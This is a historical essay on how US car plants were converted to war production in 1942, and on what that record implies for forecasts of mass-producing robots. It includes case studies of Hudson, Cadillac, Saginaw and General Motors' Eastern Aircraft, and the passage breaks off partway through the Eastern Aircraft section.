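# The conversion of American car plants to war production in 1942 as a precedent for mass-producing robots

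## The 1942 conversion and why robot forecasters cite it

In early 1942 the United States stopped making cars for civilians, and its carmakers spent the rest of the Second World War making tanks, aircraft, engines, guns and ammunition. Officials at the time called this change conversion. Some forecasters of advanced AI now cite it because they want to know how fast the world could build robots in very large numbers, and the wartime record seems to show that car factories can change their product within a few years.

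In 1938 American carmakers produced about 2.5 million passenger cars, while all other countries together produced 1.5 million. In 1940 they employed 516,062 people and sold 3,717,385 cars, according to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026), a study of the conversion for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence research institute. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the market, and independents such as Packard, Studebaker, Hudson and Nash shared the rest. The government turned to these companies because they had large engineering departments and knew how to make complicated metal goods in quantity. By the end of the war they had delivered four million engines, 2.6 million trucks, 50,000 tanks and 27,000 aircraft, according to Michiganology's *Arsenal of Democracy*. Mazzeno's *American automobile industry in the 1940s* (2021) values the work at $29 billion, about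 a fifth of everything the country manufactured for the war, and cites General Motors' estimate that two-thirds of what it made for the war was new to the company.

Forecasters argue that because car factories switched to making bombers and tanks in a few years, they could switch to robots about as quickly, given enough money or political will. Humanoid robots, which are general-purpose machines of roughly human shape, use parts much like a car's (metal, motors, batteries, electronics), as AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, starts from the wartime conversion and supposes that superintelligent AI would manage a similar one about five times faster. Kokotajlo made the same case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, citing the bombers built in former car factories.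 Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that converted car plants might produce a billion robots a year in under five years. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) is more cautious, treating the war as one of several sets of past cases and then checking it against the supply of factories and parts.

Whether the 1942 conversion supports forecasts about robot production depends on what exactly the car companies converted, and on which dates one counts as the conversion's start and end.

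### What a factory has to replace

A car starts as sheet steel and rough lumps of cast or forged metal. In the press shop, large presses squeeze the sheet between pairs of dies, which are heavy steel blocks cut to the shape of a part such as a door or roof. Workers in the body shop clamp the pressed panels in position and weld them into a shell. Rows of lathes, mills, drills and grinders cut the castings and forgings to their final size for engines, gearboxes and axles. On the assembly line, a conveyor carries each car past workers who each add a few of the finished parts. Large companies spread these stages over several sites, so a "car plant" in the wartime records may be a body plant or an engine plant that never produced a whole car.

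When the product changes, a factory can reuse its machine tools and presses, but it needs new tooling for each new part. A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe, mill or grinder, that shapes metal parts. Tooling is the equipment that fits a machine tool or press to one particular part, such as the die that shapes a panel, the fixture that holds a casting still, the jig that guides the drill, or the gauge an inspector uses to check the result. A press with a door die in it makes only one model's door. The same press can stamp any part within its size and force, but only after someone has made a die for that part. The factory keeps the press and scraps or stores the old die.

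New tooling takes time because many steps have to happen in order. Engineers break the new part down into separate operations and choose a machine for each one. They design the fixtures, toolmakers cut them, and the shop runs trial pieces until they pass inspection. American carmakers had more practice at this than anyone because they retooled for each model year. *Time* magazine reported that they were ordering tooling for their 1941 models soon after paying for the 1940 tooling. But a new car model goes through much the same operations in the same order as the last one, and an aircraft engine does not. Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, counted 93 operations on the connecting rod (the arm that joins piston to crankshaft) of an Allison aircraft engine and 25 on the same part of a Cadillac. A shop laid out for 25 operations is badly short of machines for 93, even if all its machines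 suit the work.

The car plants' machines often did not suit war production. Some machine tools could perform only one operation on one part, so they were as useless for a new product as the old dies. *Converting Industry* (1942) is the War Production Board's transcript of a meeting between trade editors and the board, the federal agency that directed industrial production. In it, one official, Philip Reed, concedes that "by and large, the tools aren't adapted for the work". His remedy was to search idle shops for machines that together would make a usable set.

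A manufacturer described at the same meeting got round the problem by changing the product to suit his machines. He stamped out a million handbag frames a week and wanted to make a loading device for a rapid-fire gun. The Army's drawing called for a casting, which needed milling and grinding, and he owned neither a mill nor a grinder. He redesigned the device in pressed steel, which halved its weight, and it worked when the Army tested it. A robot designer could presumably do the same for a frame or an outer shell, but it is harder to see how anyone would press a precision gearbox from sheet metal.

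Carmakers objected that many of their plants could not hold large weapons. This was a reasonable objection for aircraft, at least, since a War Production Board engineer put the floor space needed for final assembly at between 500,000 and two million square feet, depending on the type. A robot is smaller than a car, so the space problem should mostly disappear, but the tooling problem remains. Denain and Rivière make a related observation that, for new factories, constructing the building matters less than setting up the production line inside it.

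### Converted plants, new plants and borrowed engineers

Popular accounts tend to describe everything the car companies did in the war as conversion. A history page from San Jose State University, for instance, says they retooled their plants to produce 10 percent of the nation's warplanes and 75 percent of its aircraft engines. That description covers at least three activities, which are evidence for different things.

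Conversion proper means switching an existing factory, with its building, workers and some of its machines, from one product to another. Donald Nelson, the War Production Board's chairman, meant this when he asked industry for more output from machines "that are doing something else". Conversion went furthest where the new product resembled the old one. According to Wanek, trucks, jeeps and small miscellaneous goods came mostly from converted plants, while tanks and aircraft needed a mixture of existing and new plants.

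The government paid for and owned many of the new plants, and private companies ran them. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body founded in August 1940, financed the plants and leased them to the operators. Of the $1.53 billion it spent on facilities for the War Department, $767 million went to projects tied to carmakers. Executives liked the arrangement because they did not have to borrow to build factories that might sit empty after the war. Ford assembled its B-24 bombers in a new plant at Willow Run, Michigan, and Chrysler built its medium tanks in another near Detroit, so the two most famous products of the conversion did not come from old car factories. They can show how fast a car company could fill and run a new building, which is not what Kokotajlo's remark about bombers implies.

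Wanek reports that in October 1941 the car companies and the government planned to do 62 percent of the industry's defence work in new government-financed facilities and 38 percent in converted ones. That split probably understates what the old plants could do, since they were still making cars at a profit. Early estimates of how much of the industry's capacity could be adapted ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the carmakers' own were the lowest. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, later complained to a Senate committee that the companies had supplied inaccurate data. They had a motive to understate how much they could convert, but Wanek finds no direct evidence that they misled anyone on purpose.

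The third activity needed no car factory. William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who led the early mobilisation, turned to the carmakers chiefly for their engineers. He expected them to work out how to mass-produce a new weapon and then hand the finished design to smaller firms, and on the whole they did. Geschelin, too, rated production know-how as the industry's main contribution. This knowledge moved easily between companies. Reed told the editors that any contractor could have it for the asking, and that some early contractors had so many visitors from other firms that they wondered whether their job was to train or to produce. In the case of robots, very capable AI might well replace the engineers, which is roughly what *AI 2027* supposes, but people or machines would still have to cut the dies.

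### Three ways of counting the time

Todd says the wartime switch took "a matter of years". That is a fair summary, but the records for a single plant can support both much shorter and somewhat longer figures, so three quantities need separate names.

Time to first unit is the number of months from a firm order, or from official authorisation, to the plant's first completed product. This measure can make a conversion look faster than it was. George Mulligan of the War Production Board's conversion unit explained that a carmaker built its first tanks largely in its own tool rooms, where skilled toolmakers normally make dies and fixtures, while it was still moving machines into place for the production line. A first tank built this way proves that the company can read the drawings and hold the tolerances, but it is very little evidence of how many tanks the company can produce.

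Time to planned rate is the time from the same start to the month when the plant reaches the output its planners designed it for. This figure matters to anyone who wants to know how many tanks or robots can be built.

A head start is work on the plant, product or tools done before the date from which a conversion is usually counted. For the car industry, that date is generally early 1942, when the government ordered car production to stop. *1941* (2013), a review of the industry's year posted on a history blog, puts the carmakers' cumulative defence orders at $4.06 billion by 1 October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. That is about a seventh of the $29 billion in orders they eventually fulfilled.

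Some of the head start came through educational orders, small prewar contracts, authorised by Congress in 1938, that let a company learn to make a weapon before large orders arrived. The company had to study the design, suggest changes that would make it easier to mass-produce, and prove its manufacturing methods on a small batch. The gun maker Winchester thought one such order brought forward full production of the M1 rifle by a year. Aircraft came late to the scheme because the established aircraft makers did not want the government to train competitors. According to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, Ford, Chrysler and Hudson received $11 million only in 1941, for educational orders connected with plans to convert them to heavy bomber production.

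A hypothetical plant shows how much counts of conversion time can differ. A factory making car axles receives an educational order for gun mounts on 1 December 1940. On 1 June 1941 the Army places a firm order for 500 mounts a month, and the company starts designing tooling and buying machines while still producing axles. The tool room finishes one mount, largely by hand, on 1 December 1941. Axle production ends on 1 February 1942. Workers then clear the floor and install the machines already delivered, and the new line produces its first mount on 1 April. Machines arrive late, the Army changes the design, and new workers have to learn the job, so the plant doesn't reach 500 mounts a month until 1 June 1943.

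| Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Last axle, February 1942 | First mount off the new line, April 1942 | 2 |
| Firm order, June 1941 | First mount from the tool room, December 1941 (time to first unit) | 6 |
| Last axle, February 1942 | 500 a month, June 1943 | 16 |
| Firm order, June 1941 | 500 a month, June 1943 (time to planned rate) | 24 |
| Educational order, December 1940 | 500 a month, June 1943 | 30 |

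A company publicist could truthfully say the plant switched from axles to guns in two months, while an Army procurement officer could just as truthfully complain that it took two years. The two-month figure leaves out the earlier work, which was eight months under the firm order and six more under the educational order. It also leaves out the fourteen months between the line's first mount and its first month of 500 mounts. That makes it almost useless for forecasting robot production. The 24-month figure, which starts at the firm order, is a better comparison. If nobody has yet worked out how to make the robot in quantity, the 30-month figure, which includes the educational order, is the better guide.

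## How the government stopped car production

The United States began to rearm in earnest in May 1940, when Germany invaded France and the Low Countries. American carmakers kept building civilian cars for almost 21 months after that. For most of this period, President Franklin Roosevelt relied on requests to get war production.

Within a month of the invasion, Roosevelt revived the National Defense Advisory Commission, a body left over from the First World War, and appointed William Knudsen and other executives to it for a dollar a year. According to Wanek, the commission had formal power to approve contracts, fund factories and set priorities for materials. But the Army and Navy kept control of their own buying, and companies converted only if they chose to. War Department planners had wanted a single strong agency to run a war economy, but Roosevelt had rejected their plan in 1939 because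 he didn't want to give up so much control or take the blame for imposing it in peacetime. In October 1940 he gave the commission power to put defence orders ahead of commercial ones, but it never used that power to force anything on private industry.

Few carmakers chose to convert, and their reasons were commercial. Sales had climbed from two million cars in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941, after a decade of depression. A defence contract meant buying machines and training workers for a product that would have no market once the war ended. A company that expected to sell robots at a profit for decades would need less pressure to convert, so this cause of delay may not apply to robots. While the carmakers delayed, their plants used more steel, rubber, nickel and lead than any other civilian industry.

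### Three cuts in one year

In January 1941 Roosevelt replaced the commission with the Office of Production Management, which Knudsen ran jointly with Sidney Hillman, a union leader. Its governing council discussed car production on 21 January and decided not to recommend a general cut for the first half of the year, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946). The council asked only that steel for defence take priority over steel for domestic use.

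Three months later Knudsen called the industry together and asked for a cut of 20 percent, starting on 1 August. In his statement of 17 April, summarised in the minutes, he applied the cut to the whole model year and called it "initial". Wanek describes it as a six-month measure, but the statement is better evidence of what the companies had agreed to. After some bargaining, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler each accepted 21.5 percent, medium-sized companies accepted 15 percent, and the smallest were exempt. Knudsen measured the cut against the previous twelve months, when output was at a record, so the companies lost fewer sales than one might expect from the percentage.

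The rival Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply, under the economist Leon Henderson, thought this far too little. It was responsible for prices and civilian goods, while Knudsen's Office of Production Management was responsible for defence production. Their responsibilities overlapped in the car industry, which made both civilian and defence goods. Knudsen's council had foreseen the conflict. While the order creating Henderson's office was still in draft, the council asked for wording that would make civilian supply "subordinate to" defence needs and leave the issuing of priority orders to Knudsen's office. Henderson's office nevertheless announced a compulsory cut of 50 percent without consulting Knudsen's staff. The Office for Emergency Management (1941) reported the cut in its official bulletin of 22 July as a "tentative program". Henderson had reason to think the president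 was on his side, because Roosevelt had written to Knudsen two weeks earlier that defence needed a substantial part of the country's big durable-goods factories.

The two agencies settled on a compulsory cut of 43 percent for the year from August 1941 to July 1942. One official history gives 50 percent, but Wanek prefers 43, the figure in two other histories. Cuts in particular months could be deeper than the annual figure. In October the government set the quota for January 1942 at 204,848 cars, 51 percent below the previous January.

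Knudsen had reasons beyond loyalty to his old industry for being cautious about going further. The carmakers had warned that an arbitrary cut would throw people out of work before there were defence jobs for them, and his staff shared that fear. His staff also had no control over military requirements and did not know how much the Army and Navy would need, which made it hard to decide how many car plants to stop.

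### The last civilian cars

The attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 ended the bargaining. Congress gave Roosevelt wide emergency powers, and the government halved the January car quota. On 2 January, a Washington cable in the Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942) reported that the Office of Production Management had banned new car sales and would end civilian production within a few weeks.

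On 5 January the office met carmakers and union leaders and restored the January quota to its old level so that the companies could use up parts they had already made. The Office for Emergency Management's *Victory* (1942), the weekly bulletin of the defence agencies, forecast that the last of these cars would leave the assembly lines "around January 31". At the same meeting officials asked the industry to produce between $5 billion and $6 billion of war goods in 1942, at least double the $2.5 billion it had scheduled before Pearl Harbor. The companies already held about $4.5 billion in Army and Navy orders, and the government proposed to place another $5 billion.

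Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January, with Donald Nelson as chairman, and abolished the Office of Production Management eight days later. At its first meeting, on 20 January, the board directed the carmakers to stop building passenger cars once they had filled their January quotas.

Accounts disagree about when production ended. A wire report of 20 January, preserved in Papers Past's *War Industries*, says Nelson ordered production of cars and light trucks to stop on 1 February regardless of existing contracts. The order included cars for the armed forces, which could draw on new cars that the government had told dealers to store. Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942) gives the date as 2 February, but 1 February was a Sunday, so the two dates mean much the same thing. *Rationing on the Homefront*, a web page on wartime shortages, says the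 last official day of production was 22 February and the last civilian Ford was built on 10 February, but gives no source for either date.

The official bulletins from January support the earliest of these dates, 1 February 1942, as the best date for the end of civilian production, because the government authorised no passenger cars beyond the January quota. Ford could still have built a car on 10 February if it was late in filling its quota, since the board had tied the stop to when the quotas were filled. Nothing in the January bulletins supports 22 February.

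When the government stopped car production, it still let companies build heavy and medium trucks. Its quotas allowed 53,435 of them in February 1942, about 15 percent more than in the same month of 1941, in addition to any built for the Army and Navy. A truck plant could therefore begin war production with much the same product on the same line. *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, a history-teaching page, states that production of commercial trucks and car parts stopped along with cars, which conflicts with the government's quotas for the larger trucks.

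The order quickly increased the rest of the industry's defence work, which grew by 46 percent in the first two months after car production stopped, according to Wanek. The companies could not have expanded that fast if they had only then begun to order tools and plan layouts, so some of the growth must have come from contracts they had taken while still making cars.

### The argument over convertible capacity

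Walter Reuther made the best-known case for stopping car production sooner to get more weapons. He ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, the main car workers' union, and in December 1940 he published a plan to build 500 fighter planes a day in car factories. He argued that the industry was using only about half its capacity, because plants stood idle or ran part-time for much of the year. He wanted the companies to pool their spare machines and floor space, and to postpone their next models so that toolmakers could work on aircraft dies and fixtures instead. A board drawn equally from government, management and labour would assign the work to whichever factory suited it, regardless of owner. He thought the factories could reach the full rate within six months.

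The companies replied that few of their machine tools could do aircraft work, which required much closer tolerances, and that aircraft designs changed too often for a car-style assembly line. They also did not want to share control of their factories with a union. The two engineering objections proved right to a considerable extent. Ford had to retool for 372 changes to the initial design of the B-24 bomber, which took 290,000 hours of work.

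Reuther's target of 500 planes a day was also extremely high. Wanek puts American aircraft production from July 1940 to July 1945 at 296,429, or roughly 160 a day. At Reuther's rate, the car plants would have matched that total in under 20 months. The comparison is a little unfair because he was proposing single-engine fighters, while the wartime total includes many heavy bombers. Even so, six months was not a realistic time to reach the planned rate, though his proposal to pool machines and toolmakers was much sounder.

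The government took up some of Reuther's plan a year later. In January 1942 its labour officials proposed that car companies share machines, exchange dies and processes, and leave simple jobs such as shells to smaller firms so that large plants could concentrate on aircraft and tanks. Reuther got a seat on a new advisory committee, alongside Edsel Ford and General Motors' president, C. E. Wilson. The committee could only help develop methods, and the government still made the decisions. Reuther and Wilson were still arguing over the plan that spring, and Wayne State University's *Debate; Reuther Plan* contains a transcript of their debate.

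The early estimates of adaptable capacity, from 15 to 50 percent, were part of the same dispute. Officials who wanted conversion as badly as Reuther did confirmed much of what the carmakers said about their machines. At the War Production Board's February 1942 conference for trade editors, George Mulligan, who was looking for tank capacity, said that tank tolerances made a car "as simple a production proposition as a kiddy-car" by comparison. His colleague C. A. Woodruff loosely estimated that the country had twenty times more idle punch presses than it could use. Body plants had more presses than any other machine, but the Army mostly wanted machined parts. Some workers also had to retrain. Welders from car body plants had to spend three to six weeks qualifying to weld stainless steel before they could make aircraft exhausts.

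The carmakers damaged their credibility by revising their view of their own factories only after the government had made car production impossible. The Senate committee noted this timing and also heard Undersecretary Patterson complain about inaccurate data. Patterson believed that better figures would have let the government convert more of the industry.

That change of mind has an innocent explanation. A company estimating in 1941 how much of its plant could do war work had to leave out whatever its car lines were using, and by February 1942 those lines had stopped. The estimate also depended on whether the company counted whole weapons or parts. Very few factories could assemble a bomber, but by early 1942 a washing-machine maker was cutting gears for aircraft engines and eight makers of gas stoves had joined forces to build rudders. The car companies were probably right that their plants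 could not produce complete aircraft or tanks without major additions. But they were in no hurry to find out what else the plants could do, and nobody could force them to while cars were selling.

### What the board could order

The new board had the authority that Knudsen had lacked. It could stop or limit the manufacture of a product, decide which purchase orders a supplier must fill first, and ration materials. The War Production Board's *Priorities Orders in Force* (1942) lists the board's orders in lettered series, with L for limitation orders on products, M for materials and P for preference ratings, which determined the sequence in which suppliers filled purchase orders. By the end of 1942, about 60 limitation orders covered nearly a thousand consumer products.

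Many of the orders were very detailed. In a single week in February 1942, according to the Office for Emergency Management, the board ordered thinner tin on food cans, put all chromium under allocation and told hosiery makers to pack twice as many stockings in a box. An earlier ban on brass eyelets in shoes had saved enough metal for a million shell cases.

A limitation order could push a company towards war work without telling it what to make. Woodruff explained that typewriter factories had milling and profiling machines and workers used to fairly precise work, which makers of rifles and machine guns badly needed, so the board was preparing an order to cut typewriter production. The order would free the machines, but someone would still have to bring in a gun contract.

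The Army and Navy, not the board, chose the weapons, wrote the specifications and signed the contracts. "We don't let contracts," Philip Reed told the editors. The board introduced manufacturers to the right procurement officers and tried to speed things along. Main contractors found and supervised their own subcontractors. The board had 116 field offices to help with the matching, but Nelson warned that it could do only a very small part of this work, and that manufacturers would have to pursue the government's business as they had any other customer's.

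It also left each company to plan its own changeover. Reed would have liked each company to bring in a list of the war goods it meant to make and the earliest date by which it could tool up for them. The board's experts would then check that the date could not be brought forward. While it changed over, the company might go on making some civilian goods from materials already in stock, which would keep its workforce together. This was a sensible procedure, and the restored January car quota followed similar logic, but Reed admitted that companies generally had not brought in such plans.

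### The conference of February 1942

The editors met the board's officials on 13 February, less than two weeks after the car lines stopped. Nelson told them that the country had "wasted the golden months" it had to prepare. His examples were steel, chemicals and copper, though people sometimes read the remark as a complaint about the carmakers. He said managers in those industries had been afraid of having too much capacity after the war, and now there was no time to build more. He thought the car companies had started late but were now doing "an amazingly fine job".

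One official said the country had ten "silver months" left, meaning the rest of 1942. He argued that a weapon made then was worth ten made in 1943, when Japan and Germany might hold positions that no amount of equipment could retake. This explains why officials pressed so hard for conversion, even where a new factory would have been more efficient. Machine tools were already promised elsewhere, so Reed expected any further new plants to add very little. One of his colleagues conceded that using whatever machines were available would mean higher costs and more rejected parts, but argued for doing it anyway.

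Nelson thought the best way to get more weapons immediately was to add second and third shifts at plants already tooled for war work, rather than to convert other plants. Figures he received showed that many of these plants were running far below the 168 hours in a week. He acknowledged that adding shifts meant finding and training more workers.

James Knowlson, who ran the board's industry operations, expected large companies to convert easily. When one of them closed a radio or refrigerator line, he said, eight superintendents would be clamouring for the space to do war jobs they already had. He worried more about medium-sized firms built around a single product. He predicted that within six months almost every machine shop and factory in the country would have a full load of work. Nelson had set aside the same six months for conversion.

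The six-month forecast was about right for when the carmakers would be on war work, but too optimistic about weapons output. By Wanek's account, production grew only modestly in the first half of 1942 and rose rapidly towards the end of the year.

### Dividing up the metal

Once most factories had war orders, they began to compete for the same steel, copper and aluminium. Roosevelt's production goals for 1942 required $50 billion to $55 billion of spending, but a government study had found that the economy could sustain at most $45 billion. The armed services asked for $110 billion for 1943, and several rounds of revision reduced this to about $80 billion.

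Preference ratings could not solve this problem. A rating moves an order up the queue but does not produce more metal, and it means little if enough orders have a high one. If mills can supply 100 tons of steel in a quarter and manufacturers hold urgent orders for 130, some of those orders will go unfilled. One factory might get the steel for its tank hulls while another gets none for the gears, so the Army has no working tank and the steel in the hulls sits unused.

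The board's first remedy was the Production Requirements Plan of 1942. Every three months each manufacturer told the board how much material it needed, and the board decided how much it would get. This let the board compare total demand with total supply. But officials in Washington still had to judge requests company by company, and the board found the plan too cumbersome to keep.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced it in 1943, moved most of those decisions to the agencies that needed the materials. The board estimated the national supply of steel, copper and aluminium for the coming quarter and divided it among fourteen claimant agencies. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) lists among them the War and Navy Departments, the Maritime Commission, the Lend-Lease office, which supplied the allies, and an office that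 represented civilians. Each military service then divided its allotment among its own contractors. In the example above, if the Army had asked for 52 of the 130 tons, the board might allot it 40. The Army would then have to decide whether to give up some tanks or some trucks before anyone cut steel for a vehicle that could not be finished.

The plan went into partial operation on 1 April 1943 and full operation on 1 July, seventeen months after the last civilian cars were built. The carmakers had switched to war work long before then, so the plan cannot have sped up their conversion. It affected how steadily they could run afterwards. They still had periodic shortages, but Wanek thinks the plan probably spared them worse interruptions.

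## General Motors and Hudson: existing car plants that changed product

Some car plants were making war goods within weeks of losing their car work, and the companies publicized this. Hudson claimed that it switched one plant to aircraft parts in 29 days, and popular accounts say Cadillac took 55 days to produce its first light tank. Both figures are probably accurate, but the counts begin after preparation had started and end before full production. General Motors left a much fuller record of five East Coast plants that it converted to naval aircraft. Those plants took seven to nine months to fly their first planes and more than two years to reach peak output.

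### Hudson's 29 days

Hudson, one of Detroit's smaller carmakers, reported that its plant was making aircraft parts "29 days after automobile equipment was moved out of the building". It released the figure with two photographs of the same factory floor, first empty and then full of machines. The caption survives in Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production*, among the papers of the industry's wartime trade body. The count seems to begin with a cleared floor, so it excludes the removal of the old machines and all the planning.

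According to the caption, Hudson was working on arms contracts "long before production of automobiles ended", and it had shared in the 1941 educational orders for heavy bombers. Many of the machines in the second photograph had made cars before Hudson's engineers adapted them for aircraft work, so the company converted machines as well as a building. But the engineers must have chosen those machines and designed fixtures for them well before day 29, and Hudson gave no date for the order.

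It gave no monthly target or output either, so the claim doesn't show how long it took to reach the planned rate. A parts plant is also easier to start than an aircraft plant, because it can begin production as soon as the machines for one bracket are ready, while an aircraft plant has to wait for the last of several thousand parts.

A similar move at Tarrytown, New York, shows roughly how long the physical work alone could take. General Motors already made aircraft wings in one building there, and late in 1942 the Army stopped ordering trucks from the Chevrolet plant next door. Chevrolet's workers began dismantling their line on 23 December, while the last trucks were still coming off it. The company reinforced the floor and rewired the building for better lighting. It moved in more than 83 tons of equipment during the last week of March and started the first conveyor on 8 April, 106 days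 after the dismantling began. At Baltimore, where the aircraft plant and the truck plant shared a brick wall, the same job took eight weeks. In both places the company already had trained workers and was making the product. Hudson's 29 days was fast, but it is believable for a floor that needed little building work.

### Which tank Cadillac built in 55 days

Cadillac built the M5, a light tank of about 15 tons. Accounts of the 55 days usually give no start date, but production records narrow it down. Joe DeMarco's monthly figures in *M5/M5A1 Stuart Light Tank and M8 75mm Howitzer Gun Carriage* put the first three tanks of Cadillac's main order in April 1942, and Military Trader's *Spotlight* dates the start of production in Detroit to the same month. Some accounts put the first tank in March. If Cadillac finished it on 31 March, the 55 days began on 4 February, just after the government stopped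 civilian car production. So the count most likely starts from Cadillac's last cars.

By then the company had been working on the tank for months. It had suggested to the Army's Ordnance Department that the M3 light tank could use two Cadillac car engines and Cadillac's Hydra-Matic automatic gearbox. In the autumn of 1941 engineers fitted them to a standard M3, which covered 500 miles without trouble, according to Weapons and Warfare. The Army was short of the Continental radial engines that the M3 normally used, so it approved the new version as the M5 in February 1942.

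For the M5 tank, Cadillac could keep making its own engine and gearbox, which are among the hardest parts of any vehicle to tool up for. Each tank used two of the company's 110-horsepower V8s. Mac's Motor City Garage's *Cadillac Goes to War, 1942-45* credits this standard drivetrain with making the M5 relatively easy to manufacture. The hull, turret and tracks were new to Cadillac, but the Army had already settled the tank's basic design.

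In September, Cadillac also began building the M8, a self-propelled howitzer on the same chassis. The plant had produced little when the 55 days ended, according to DeMarco's figures for both vehicles.

| Month in 1942 | M5 and M5A1 tanks | M8 howitzer carriages |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3 | 0 |
| May | 16 | 0 |
| June | 60 | 0 |
| July | 123 | 0 |
| August | 240 | 0 |
| September | 382 | 1 |
| October | 465 | 24 |
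| November | 416 | 101 |
| December | 469 | 247 |

Cadillac's tank output levelled off in October, eight months after the Army approved the design and about a year after the trial vehicle ran. December's total, the highest it reached with the M5 series, was only four tanks more, so October is a fair estimate of when the tank line reached its planned rate. The plant's combined output of tanks and howitzer carriages was still rising in December. Even if December is taken as the date of full output, ten months from approval is very quick by wartime standards.

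Two other plants started on the same tank that summer and grew more slowly. Massey-Harris, a maker of farm machinery, built four in July 1942 and 84 in November, its fifth month, compared with 240 in Cadillac's fifth month. General Motors' Southern California Division, whose tanks some accounts wrongly credit to Cadillac, went from 21 in August to 172 in December. Their smaller orders explain part of the difference, but Cadillac also had the advantage of making the tank's engines itself.

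### Trucks and jeeps

Truck plants had even less to change, which helps explain why Wanek found that military trucks and jeeps came mostly from converted plants. Manufacturers could keep their machine tools and many of their dies, buy from the same suppliers and give most workers jobs they already knew. About a tenth of the trucks Dodge built during the war went to civilian users, so the military and civilian trucks must have been similar enough to build side by side.

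The jeep was a new design, but it too had a head start. According to Trotta's *American Automotive Industry During World War Two*, the first Willys jeeps came off the company's line in Toledo, Ohio, in mid-1941, more than six months before civilian car production stopped. When the Army wanted more than Willys could build, Ford took a licence and made jeeps to the Willys specification. The industry produced about 660,000 jeeps in all.

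The 2.6 million military trucks are the largest vehicle total in the car industry's wartime record, but they are the least useful for a robot forecast because they show only that a vehicle plant can keep making vehicles. A robot maker could count on similar continuity only for parts that cars already contain, such as battery packs or wiring.

### Saginaw's machine guns

General Motors built a new factory to make machine guns at Saginaw Steering Gear, its Michigan division that made steering parts. According to a history of the plant from Michigan Technological University, the factory covered 245,000 square feet and at first made only guns, while the old steering plant kept running. The division split its engineers and managers between the two. Writers on wartime industry often cite Saginaw's guns. *Manufacturing Flexibility in a Crisis* (Fall, 2020) describes the division's conversion from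 car parts to guns, with its "Gun Plant" running within a couple of months, and mentions only in passing that the engineers had to design a new facility.

Army ordnance officials in Detroit first asked Saginaw in 1937 whether it could make the Browning M1919A4, a .30-calibre machine gun, with the methods it used for steering gear. In April 1939 the Army paid for an engineering study, according to American Rifleman's *General Motors Went To War*. *One Million Browning Machine Guns* (2015), a web page about a General Motors pamphlet, dates the educational order for 500 guns to 29 May 1940; Michigan Tech dates it to 15 June. The production contract came that September. Saginaw completed the first gun in the new plant on 27 March 1941, a little over six months after the contract, ten months after the educational order and about four years after the first approach. Civilian car production continued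 for another ten months, so this case does not show how fast a plant could convert in 1942.

Saginaw is famous for having made 28,728 guns by March 1942, roughly a hundred times the 280 its contract called for by then. But 280 was a very cautious opening target. The September 1940 order gave Saginaw 20,005 guns to make, and the division exceeded its whole share by about 44 percent in 18 months, which is still an excellent result, though a less extraordinary one.

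Saginaw also cut the cost steeply, from a contract price of $667 a gun to $141.44 by March 1942 and $54.72 by the end of the war. Arms experts had believed that nobody could mass-produce this gun, because workers had to machine each part, try its fit, then machine and fit it again. The gun had 190 components, compared with an average of 29 in a steering assembly, and needed as many as 77 operations in sequence.

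Saginaw's engineers made the gun easier to produce largely by redesigning its parts. They replaced many pieces of machined rolled steel with castings in ArmaSteel, a tough cast iron. The lock frame went from eight parts to one and the cover from seven to one. The redesign cut the machining steps for the barrel support from 24 to 10, according to American Rifleman's *The Gun Plant* (2024). The engineers also cut the number of different steels from 37 to 16, which halved the tooling changeovers. Labour per gun fell by three-quarters, from 76 hours to 19, while the price fell by more than nine-tenths, so the opening price probably included a large allowance for set-up costs and for things going wrong.

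New equipment also played a large part. American Rifleman reports that General Motors' gun contract set aside $28.8 million to buy and install 8,000 pieces of equipment. Three other General Motors parts divisions made Brownings under the same programme, and at least one was closer to a conversion. A wartime newspaper photograph in Utah Digital Newspapers' *Auto Plants Are Geared for War Production* shows finished guns at the Brown-Lipe-Chapin works in Syracuse, New York, "where auto parts once grew". The caption gives no dates.

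In 1943 Saginaw took over the Irwin-Pedersen furniture factory in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and retooled it to make the M1 carbine, a light rifle. The contractor there had failed to make a sufficiently rugged version. Saginaw made 517,000 carbines, about half in Grand Rapids and about half in its own gun plant. The division had already been making guns for two years when it took over the factory, and that experience probably mattered more than anything in the factory itself.

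As part of a larger argument about automation, Fall says he thinks Saginaw could change products quickly because its machines were simple. A setter could swap the fixtures and spindles on a drill press, and a skilled operator could learn the new sequence quickly. He reports that modern car-parts factories typically begin planning a retooling at least five years ahead. Fall worked for a company that sold flexible robot systems, so he had a commercial reason to stress how hard retooling is. Some of the machines of 1942 were also single-purpose, and so less adaptable than he implies. But his basic point is reasonable, and it suggests that a modern plant may take longer to convert than the wartime plants did.

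### Eastern Aircraft: five plants and two aeroplanes

General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division is much closer to the kind of conversion robot forecasters have in mind. It used ordinary car and parts factories, whose workers knew almost nothing about aircraft, to build a complicated machine. Four of the five plants had made bodies, trim or batteries, but never a whole vehicle.

The plants were short of work before the government stopped car production. The one at Trenton, New Jersey, made door handles and bright trim, and restrictions on scarce metals closed it on 12 December 1941. A representative of the Linden assembly plant, also in New Jersey, went to Washington to look for contracts and heard that Grumman needed help. Grumman built the Wildcat, the Navy's carrier fighter, and was about to start mass production of the Avenger, a torpedo bomber. The Naval History and Heritage Command explains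 that Grumman lacked the space to make enough of both and also develop its new Hellcat fighter. According to the encyclopedia article *Eastern Aircraft Division*, the Linden representative expected to make components and was surprised that Grumman wanted a complete aircraft, then surprised again when the request grew to two types.

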